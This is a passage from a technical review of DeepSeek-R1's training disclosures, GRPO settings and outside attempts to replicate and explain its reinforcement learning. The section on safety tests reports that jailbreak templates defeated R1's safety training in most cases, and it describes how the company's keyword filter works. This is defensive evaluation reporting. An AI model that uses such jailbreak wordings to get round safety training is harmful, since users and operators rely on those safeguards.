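DeepSeek published GRPO's formula in January 2025 without values for its two constants, the drift penalty β and the clip ratio ε. Guo and colleagues later gave β as 0.001 and ε as 10, and called the clip ratio crucial. A ratio that is too low stops many tokens from contributing to learning and leaves the model weaker, while one that is too high can make training unstable.

The effect comes from how DeepSeek batched the work. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 answers, and the training program split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each one. All 16 updates compared the changing model with the same older copy, so the ratio ρ could move further from 1 as the updates accumulated. By the tenth batch, for example, earlier updates might have raised the probability of a token in a correct answer from 1% to 1.3%, a ratio of 1.3. With ε at 0.2, a common choice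 for PPO, the cap is 1.2, so that token would no longer contribute to the update. With ε at 10, the cap is 11, so it still would.

DeepSeek stated a clip ratio of 10 only for R1's first RL stage. The settings it gave for R1-Zero have the same learning rate, β and group size but no clip ratio, so R1-Zero likely used 10 too, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. The contribution list in the long version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large clip ratio and two others with helping to show its importance. DeepSeek had finished training R1 before it published the first paper, so it could have included the number then. Outsiders went without it for about 240 days, nearly twice the 130 days between o1 and R1. They could still look for a good value by trial and error, so they had to do extra training runs but were probably delayed by much less than 240 days.

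### A setting that changed during training

The Nature article also disclosed a training change that affects the best-known claim about R1-Zero. In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the growth in the model's answer length was "not the result of external adjustments" but an intrinsic development. In the Nature article's Methods section, they reported capping answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of 10,400, then doubling the cap to 65,536. They wrote that accuracy and answer length both jumped as a result.

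The researchers raised the length cap at about the time the word "wait" became much more common in R1-Zero's reasoning. The cap cannot explain the earlier growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which happened well below the first limit, but the late jump followed the change. Guo and colleagues still repeated in their main text that only intrinsic adaptation had driven the increase. Readers of the January paper could not have noticed this discrepancy.

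The article gives no reason why R1-Zero's reported AIME 2024 accuracy is higher than in the January paper, although the majority-voting figure is still 86.7%.

### The missing questions

DeepSeek has published only counts, descriptions and samples of its RL questions. According to the supplement, the mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the science questions, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%. The logic set mixes puzzles from the web with artificial ones, such as ciphers and the game of making 24 from four numbers.

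The counts do not fit the length of the training run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of questions, so the set should have contained

$$\frac{10{,}400 \times 32}{1.6} = 208{,}000$$

questions. The text of the supplement lists only 88,000 reasoning questions, and its table, which appears to count the bug-fixing problems within the programming total, lists 80,000. With 88,000 questions, the run would have made about 3.8 passes instead of 1.6. Adding the 78,000 general questions on helpfulness and harmlessness brings the total to 166,000, which is still too few, and the rule-based rewards used for R1-Zero could not have scored them. Counting a step as a whole round of 8,192 answers would make the gap larger.

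DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than for R1, or one of the figures may be wrong. DeepSeek does not explain the difference in any of the three versions. A group that copied the method using the listed counts might train on fewer than half as many questions as DeepSeek did and repeat each one more than twice as often, which could lead the model to memorise answers.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. GRPO needs questions that the model can solve only some of the time, and the published counts do not show how many met that condition. Without the full set, outsiders also cannot check DeepSeek's statement that its mathematics questions all predate 2023.

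DeepSeek's public statements about releasing the data are confusing. The Nature article points to data samples on the code-sharing site GitHub and in the Zenodo archive. The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* announces a release of both the supervised and the RL data, but has the placeholder "xxx" where the address should be. It also says that DeepSeek attached data for the reviewers, who may therefore have seen more than the public.

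DeepSeek disclosed more about how it prepared data. It used 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their tests private, so its researchers had to create their own tests to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate tests. They discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept the remaining tests that known incorrect solutions failed. Another group can apply this procedure to its own problems without DeepSeek's data.

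### What peer review changed

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Scientific American reprint of a news report by Nature's own staff. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Its researchers also answered a question about whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek first published R1's cost in the supplement.

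The Nature article keeps some of the more dramatic language from January, including the "aha moment" and the phrase "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning (RL). It drops the claim to be the first open research to show that RL alone could produce reasoning. The supplement adds DeepSeek's warning about R1's vivid style of reasoning.

One reviewer was Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts R1's weights. He welcomed the publication as a precedent and argued that unless developers share much of their process, outsiders will find it very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. His argument concerns safety as well as scientific credit, since a reviewer who knows how a developer trained a model knows better where to look for faults. As a small example, outsiders could not see that a change in settings had contributed to behaviour DeepSeek had described as spontaneous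 until they learned about the length cap.

Review is also a limited check on the published training method. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes DeepSeek's willingness to let outside scientists examine its models as rare for an AI company. Examining a finished model can confirm its scores, but confirming that the method produces such a model would require repeating the training, which took DeepSeek 147,000 GPU hours, not counting the training of V3.

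### Safety tests after the release

The January 2025 paper contained no safety evaluation. DeepSeek's later report covers six public tests and an in-house set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. The researchers also combined the in-house questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe, and its judgements matched human ones in over 95% of a sample. The figures below, from the long version of *DeepSeek-R1*, are the percentages of unsafe responses.

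| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

The filter is part of DeepSeek's online service. It compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the response. It works largely by refusing, and with the filter on, R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbreaking requests. People who download the weights do not get this protection unless they build it themselves, as DeepSeek advises. The results for o1 and GPT-4o include whatever filters OpenAI applies, so the comparison is a better measure of the risk from each model as people would use it than of the models themselves.

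DeepSeek collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025, so at least part of this testing took place after the release, and the company may have had little of the report to publish in January. Still, the weights had been publicly available for eight months when DeepSeek published evidence that simple jailbreaks defeated the model's training against harmful answers. OpenAI had published a safety report for o1 but kept its method secret.

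### The code releases of February 2025

DeepSeek released code between the first paper and the Nature article. In what it called Open Source Week, which began on 24 February 2025, it put several of its internal tools on GitHub:

- *FlashMLA* runs V3's compressed attention efficiently on Nvidia processors of the H800's generation.
- *DeepEP* handles the traffic between experts on different machines.
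- *DeepGEMM* multiplies matrices, including in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used to train V3.
- *DualPipe* is the scheduling algorithm from V3's training, and *EPLB* decides which busy experts to copy and where to place the copies.
- *3FS* is a file system for feeding data to large clusters, and *smallpond* is a data-processing tool built on it.

These tools make a model like V3 cheaper to train and run, but they do not include the program that carried out R1's reinforcement learning. The supplement later described that program as four modules. The first has the model write answers, the second runs the learned scorers and the reference copy, the third checks answers by rule, and the fourth updates the model. The rule checks run at the same time as the first two modules because executing code against tests is slow. After each phase, the system moves models it no longer needs out of the processors'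 memory to make room for the next.

Several of the parts were already public by the end of February. The module that writes answers uses vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and makes extra copies of busy experts, a task that EPLB plans. The training module uses DualPipe. A skilled engineering team could therefore assemble a similar system, though it would have to write and debug the connections between the parts. That work is a much heavier burden for a small group than for a large company, so leaving out the program protected DeepSeek more from universities than from its main commercial rivals.

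### What the documents can establish

The three versions are good evidence of what DeepSeek disclosed and when, but they cannot establish that the disclosed recipe is enough to rebuild R1. Researchers may leave out a step because it seems too ordinary to mention, and readers cannot detect the gap if the description is coherent, as the January 2025 paper was without a clip ratio. A missing detail may also turn out not to matter, because another value or another set of questions works just as well. Only attempts to train a model from the published description can show which omissions prevent a rebuild and which only slow it down.

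## Attempts to rebuild R1 from the published method

Researchers began trying to rebuild R1 before the end of January 2025, and by spring there were enough attempts for a survey. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues attributed the number of attempts partly to DeepSeek withholding training data and settings.

Some outside groups had R1 answer thousands of questions and trained smaller models to imitate the answers, as DeepSeek had done to make its six distilled models. This approach relies on R1's written reasoning and uses almost nothing from the paper. Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning, which tests the published method.

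### Copying R1's reasoning

To copy R1, a group collects questions, mostly from mathematics and programming contests, and has R1 write one or more solutions to each. A program then checks the final answers or runs the code, and the group fine-tunes a smaller model on the solutions that pass. A simple rule for checking answers can reject correct ones in an unexpected format. Bespoke Labs, which made one of the early datasets, kept 25% of its mathematics examples when a rule checked the answers and 73% when a language model did.

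The table below compares eight training sets by the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on each. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues and from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Training set | Examples | Who wrote the reasoning | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 1.4 million | R1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek's own (unreleased) | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | R1 | 73.0 |
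| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 56.7 |
| s1K | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | R1, other models and people | 57.1 |

Training on more examples helped, but a model trained on 800,000 scored only 16 points higher than one trained on 1,000. Choosing the questions well mattered more. The Light-R1 team started from a million mathematics problems and kept the ones that a small model usually got wrong. A model trained on the team's 79,000 examples did as well as one trained on DeepSeek's full set.

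The source of the reasoning also mattered. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos were the same size, but Bespoke-Stratos, which used R1's reasoning, produced a model that scored 20 points higher. Sky-T1 was online by 9 January 2025, before R1's release, and its reasoning came from a model whose weights Alibaba had released in November 2024. Outsiders were therefore already training models on visible reasoning, and R1 gave them much better text to use.

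#### Open R1

Hugging Face's *Open R1* is an attempt to rebuild the whole pipeline in public, with DeepSeek's paper as the guide. The team planned three steps:

1. Match DeepSeek's distilled models by training on reasoning from R1.
2. Repeat the pure RL that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require new large question sets.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several training stages, as DeepSeek did for R1.

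On 10 February 2025 the team released R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems, and on 11 March it released about 100,000 solutions to 10,000 programming-contest problems. On 26 May it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, code and science, and declared the first step complete.

Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes a test of the published method. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five passes over 350,000 examples on eight processors. DeepSeek had trained its own model from the same base with two or three passes over 800,000 examples. The two models scored similarly on three of four tests, and DeepSeek's did clearly better on the fourth, MATH.

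| Test | Hugging Face's model (%) | DeepSeek's model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The project page marks neither of the other two steps as complete, and the May announcement is the latest entry in its news.

#### How little copying is enough

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest method that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is about seven GPU hours, or $14 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its own costs.

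The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It rose further to 56.7% when, at answering time, the program replaced the marker that ends the model's reasoning with the word "Wait". The model then continued reasoning and often caught its own mistakes.

A week after releasing this model, the group had R1 write new reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and trained again. Without the trick, the new model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. It scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 26.7% for the Gemini version and 49.6% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Training on all 59,000 Gemini examples had been no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000, but training on 1,000 examples picked at random had given much worse results.

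#### Testing the copying recipe

DeepSeek published little about how it chose its supervised examples, so Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to work out how to choose them. In each, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model and compared scores.

Some of their results went against common practice. None of the methods they tried for filtering out bad answers significantly improved the trained model, although DeepSeek and most of its imitators had tried to keep only correct ones. The s1 data is consistent with this, since a grading model judged only 63% of its R1 solutions correct. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. QwQ-32B, a later Alibaba model, was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on the tests.

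The group used its second dataset, with a million examples, to train a 32-billion-parameter model that was the first to match DeepSeek's distilled one using only public reasoning data. For the third, with 1.2 million examples, the group replaced R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's. By June 2025, outsiders had a better method for training small distilled models than DeepSeek's.

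#### How far to trust the scores

Different testers got different results from the same model. DeepSeek reported 72.6% on AIME 2024 for its distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face measured 69.7%, and a comparison table by Muennighoff and colleagues lists 58.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

Reported scores for the same model can differ by even more. On GPQA Diamond, Guha and colleagues scored DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model at 33.2%, while Hugging Face scored it at 50.5% and DeepSeek at 49.1%. Guha's group reported beating that model by 20.5 points on this test, but the lead would be about three points using Hugging Face's figure.

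Hugging Face also retested all six of DeepSeek's distilled models on four benchmarks and got within about one to three standard deviations of the reported scores. This is good evidence that DeepSeek reported its scores honestly.

Leaked test questions are another problem. Zhang and colleagues counted only two projects, Light-R1 and LIMO, that reported properly removing test questions from their data. The s1 group also describes a filter for shared runs of words, so that count is slightly harsh. The Light-R1 team found MATH test problems in several public sets, including those from Open R1 and OpenThoughts. Many of the sets took their questions from the same collection, NuminaMath, so similar results from different groups are not fully independent.

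### Repeating the reinforcement learning

The fairest target for outsiders is DeepSeek's own RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, because anyone can download that base model. The model scores about 4.5% on AIME 2024 before training, and DeepSeek's run reached 47.0%. In March 2025, three groups published RL runs on the same base model.

| Run | Algorithm | Questions | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
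| DeepSeek | GRPO | not published | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO | 8,000 | 27.2 | 82.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO | 129,000 | 48.1 | 92.2 |
| DAPO | modified GRPO | 17,000 | 50 | not reported |

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, followed the published method most closely. They used GRPO, rewarded only correct final answers and did no fine-tuning beforehand. They kept everything else simple so that they could apply the same settings to ten base models. They took questions from two standard mathematics sets, capped answers at 8,192 tokens (DeepSeek allowed 32,768) and used the common clip ratio of 0.2. The 32-billion-parameter model improved greatly but scored 20 points below DeepSeek's.

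DAPO reported nearly the same result, with its first run using plain GRPO reaching 30%. Two groups that followed the January paper with ordinary settings had therefore reached about 30%, and both were missing something that DeepSeek knew or had.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, closed the gap by going back to PPO, the older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward. Hu's group, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, found PPO stable without any special additions once two of its settings were right. With both set to 1, the formula for judging a token reduces to

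$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where *R* is the reward for the finished answer and *V*(*s_t*) is the second model's prediction at that point in the text. A token gets credit if the answer turned out better than the second model expected when the token was written.

Each training step used 128 questions with 64 answers each, and the program updated the model only once before collecting new answers. The unpublished clip ratio therefore did not matter. When the program computed the update, the model was still identical to the version that wrote the answers, so the cap set by the clip ratio never applied.

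Hu's group also dropped two parts of DeepSeek's published recipe. They left out the reward for following the format because the base model picked up the format quickly without it. They removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model because training went better without it in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's headline claim is that its model needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but those steps were much larger. The model trained for 1,200 steps of 8,192 answers each, or 9.8 million answers in total. DeepSeek's run took about 10,000 steps. If each step used 512 answers, as in R1-Zero's training, the total was about 5.1 million, and Hu's group generated nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek to get the same result.

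### What DAPO changed in GRPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, instead repaired GRPO. The group, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, published on 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1. They wrote that other groups' difficulties in reproducing R1 suggested "critical training details may have been omitted in the R1 paper". Their table reports the results as they added their changes to plain GRPO one at a time.

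| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| + raise the upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | 3 |
| + weight every token equally | 42 | 1 |
| + drop questions that teach nothing | 50 | 8 |

A training program has to cut off answers that run too long, and it normally gives them the same reward as wrong answers. This can mislead the model, because the reasoning up to that point may have been sound. Yu's group left cut-off answers out of the update.

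The usual clip ratio of 0.2 caps a token with a probability of 1% at 1.2%, but a token at 90% has no effective limit because its cap would be 108%. Training therefore favors what the model already tends to write over unusual choices. The group saw answers to the same question become nearly identical, so they raised the upper limit to 0.28. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because they feared that loosening the lower limit would push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

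DeepSeek's much looser ratio of 10 eases the same restriction, but Yu's group could not have known that number in March.

Ignoring overlong answers gives the model no reason to be brief, so the group added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the 20,480-token limit. A correct answer normally earns 1, but one of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 0.5.

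The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. Long, valuable reasoning then has too little influence, and long stretches of gibberish are penalized too little. Yu's group gave every token equal weight by averaging over all the tokens in the group of answers at once. The gain was only one point, but they reported that training became more stable.

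With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if its answers are all right or all wrong, and as the model improves, it gets all the answers right on more and more questions. The program now discards both kinds of question and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full of questions with mixed results.

Together with the removal of the drift penalty, these changes give the DAPO objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{low},\,1+\varepsilon_{high})\,A_i\big)\right]$$

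where |*oᵢ*| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and the program keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer among the *G* attempts.

The table might have shown a different gain for each change if the group had added the changes in another order. The group averaged each score over 32 attempts at the exam, which reduces the noise in testing but not the effect of chance in a single training run.

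The largest gain came from fixing a flaw that anyone could have found in the published formula. Hu's group had already avoided it by removing questions that a model always or never solved. Zeng's group also found that training failed when the questions were too hard for the model. All three teams had to work out for themselves how hard the questions should be, because DeepSeek had published almost nothing about this.

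Yu's group also rewrote its 17,000 questions so that every answer was a whole number, because a checker that misreads a formula gives the wrong reward. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 was rewritten to give the answer's form as *k* − *m*√*n* and ask for *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19. The group released the questions and the training code. Open-Reasoner-Zero came with questions, code, settings and weights. Neither paper reports GPU hours, so readers can't compare their training costs with DeepSeek's.

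### Whether the paper was enough

The January paper gave nearly enough information to reproduce DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters. Its central claim, that RL with rule-based rewards applied directly to a base model produces long reasoning and large gains, held up. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO equalled DeepSeek's result within about two months, but only after changing the algorithm or adding techniques that the paper did not mention. Since they succeeded by different means, the details that DeepSeek left out were useful but replaceable.

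None of these projects rebuilt R1 at full size. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the largest model in the RL runs above. The best of those runs scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. None of the projects repeated the four-stage sequence that turned V3's base model into R1, though Open R1 had planned to do so as its third step.

Computing power was probably the main obstacle. V3's weights were public, so a group could have started from the same base model, but repeating R1-Zero's training would have cost about $200,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price, even if the run had worked the first time. A group without DeepSeek's RL program would also have had to write its own, one that could spread such a large model over many machines.

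The missing data was less of a barrier, at least for mathematics. Groups collected between 8,000 and 129,000 questions from public sources, and they built on each other's work. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, used mathematics questions from both Open R1 and Tulu 3. Working out the details missing from the published method took weeks of experiments.

Researchers also had little reason to rebuild R1 at full scale. Anyone who wanted the model could download it, so an exact copy would have had scientific but almost no practical value. Groups with limited budgets got more from smaller models, on which they could run many experiments. The lack of a full-scale copy is therefore weak evidence that the paper was insufficient.

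DeepSeek's warning that RL did little for small models proved partly right. In Zeng's experiments, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 0.3% to 15.6%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's model of the same size reached 17.9%, but DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored over 50%.

Some cheap results look more impressive than they are. *Tina* used RL to adjust a small set of parameters added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which then solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3%), at a cost of $9. The starting model had very probably already learned from reasoning text, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's training brought an ordinary Qwen base model of the same size to only 3.5%.

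### Base models that could already reason

Most of the replications started from Qwen2.5, which Zeng and colleagues argue makes the results hard to generalise. Alibaba trained these base models on large amounts of synthetic text, and they already followed instructions and checked their own work before any RL. To see how much this mattered, Zeng's group applied its recipe to models from several companies. The scores below are percentages before and after training.

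| Base model | MATH before | MATH after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 19.4 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6 | 78.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.6 | 70.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.6 | 82.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

Every model improved on MATH, so the method does not depend on Qwen. But the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored lower after training than Qwen2.5 7B did before it. A group that tried to reproduce R1's results with Llama might have concluded that the published method hardly worked.

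The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify four behaviors in the models' answers: backtracking from mistakes, checking results, breaking problems into parts and working through cases. In Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, these behaviors were common from the start and changed little during training. In Mistral Small 24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50% of answers. RL can therefore create such behaviors in a model that lacks them, but in the Qwen models it mostly lengthened existing reasoning.

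Yu and colleagues reported the opposite for Qwen2.5-32B, which showed virtually no checking or reflection early in training but did later. Their evidence is a pair of sample answers, while Zeng's group tracked these habits across a whole test set, so Zeng's account is better supported. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

The s1 experiment raises the same doubt about copying. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples nearly doubled the model's AIME score, though that is far too little data to teach a model competition mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of that work, concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. If so, much of what outsiders achieved in 2025 depended on the unpublished data Alibaba had used to train its base models. The same uncertainty applies to R1, because DeepSeek has not published V3's training text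 either.

Settling the question requires a reasoning model whose entire training history is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI released that November. The institute published the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage, starting with the base model. It called the 32-billion-parameter version the strongest fully open reasoning model at the time, close to but behind Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, which had trained on about six times as many tokens.

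With Olmo 3, researchers can trace a passage of reasoning back to the training text it resembles. They can also check how much worked-out reasoning the base model was trained on before RL began, which nobody outside Alibaba or DeepSeek can do for Qwen2.5 or V3.

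## Experiments on why the training method works

The groups that rebuilt R1 showed that the published method works on other models, but their results did not make clear why. From March 2025, researchers changed the base model, the algorithm, the rewards or the amount of computing and measured the effect. Most wanted to know how much ability RL creates and how much it only brings out of a base model that already had it. The answer affects what a laboratory protects by hiding its recipe. If RL mostly brings out abilities the base model gained in pre-training, the recipe is of little use to anyone without a strong base model.

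### Self-reflection before any RL

DeepSeek had attributed R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider, including its "aha moment", to RL. Sceptics had found the same habit in Qwen models that had not been trained with RL, but nobody had checked V3's base model, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities, tested that model within 60 days of R1's release in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran it on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's published prompt and counted self-reflection by combining a keyword search with a language model's judgement.

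The base model already reflected fairly often. In one answer it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, which fits DeepSeek's finding that reflective words became several times as frequent during training. RL therefore amplified a behavior the model had already learned in pre-training. More reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Liu's group also found that the choice of prompt can make gains from RL look larger than they are. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics tests when given only the question, 26.5% with Alibaba's own prompt format and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. The group suspects that Alibaba's pre-training text included questions joined to their answers, and that the bare question was therefore the format most like the training text.

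In RL runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the model could reach about 40% with every prompt format, given suitable training questions. When prompted with only the question, it scored 33.1% before RL, so training added about seven points. With DeepSeek's prompt it started at 7.9%, so RL appeared to add more than 30 points, but most of that gain only restored performance the prompt had suppressed.

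### The length bias in GRPO

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and DeepSeek took this as the model learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues pointed out that GRPO's formula lengthens wrong answers regardless of what the model learns, because it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length in tokens.

Dividing by an answer's length gives each token of a short answer more weight than each token of a long one. The model therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more than long ones, and its wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, the division favours shorter ones.

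Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions for no good reason. If one of 16 answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies the update by about 4.1. If eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2.

The group's remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), leaves out both divisions and the drift penalty:

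$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big)\right],\quad \tilde{A}_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Liu's group compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With plain GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after rewards had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, which saved computing, while accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

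The group then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the resulting model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. This was far higher than other groups' RL-trained models of the same size, but the starting model had already been specialized for mathematics.

The DAPO group had criticised the same averaging four days earlier. The flaw was also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided by answer length even though the PPO formula does not.

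Later work disagrees about how much this matters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study led from Meta, compared three ways of normalising the advantages, including Dr. GRPO's, and found that they performed similarly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias does little harm in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. The bias does more harm in GSPO, a later algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

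The remedies also have drawbacks. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier. According to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), weighting all tokens equally, as DAPO does, gives more influence to whichever answers are longer on average, the right ones or the wrong ones.

The bias therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only a little, but it weakens DeepSeek's interpretation of its graph. R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because of the formula, and the late jump in length followed a change in the length cap.

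### Whether RL adds ability

#### The pass@k test

A model that becomes more accurate may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each question *k* times, and the question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with *k* in the hundreds estimates the share of questions within the model's reach. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected score on that question is

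$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two questions, and a base model solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it solves the easier question in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one, so its pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts per question, however, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier question and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 96%. The trained model's average is 50%.

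Yue's group, most of it at Tsinghua University, found this pattern repeatedly. They took models that open replications had released, including SimpleRL-Zoo's, DAPO's and Liu's, and compared each with its base model on mathematics tests. They did the same for coding and for mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

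A model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 such questions for each model. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25.

They also trained the same model with six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. In every case the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts. Only the distilled model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 had supplied solutions that the small model would not have found by itself.

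In the 2024 DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues had already reported that RL improved the accuracy of the majority answer but not pass@k. They suggested that RL had made right answers more common without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the result on two small Qwen models.

#### Replies to the test

Nvidia researchers got the opposite result in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), where they started with DeepSeek's distilled models. These models had already learned long reasoning, and RL raised their pass@k on both mathematics and programming at every value of k from 8 to 64. The researchers extended the programming test to 1,024 attempts.

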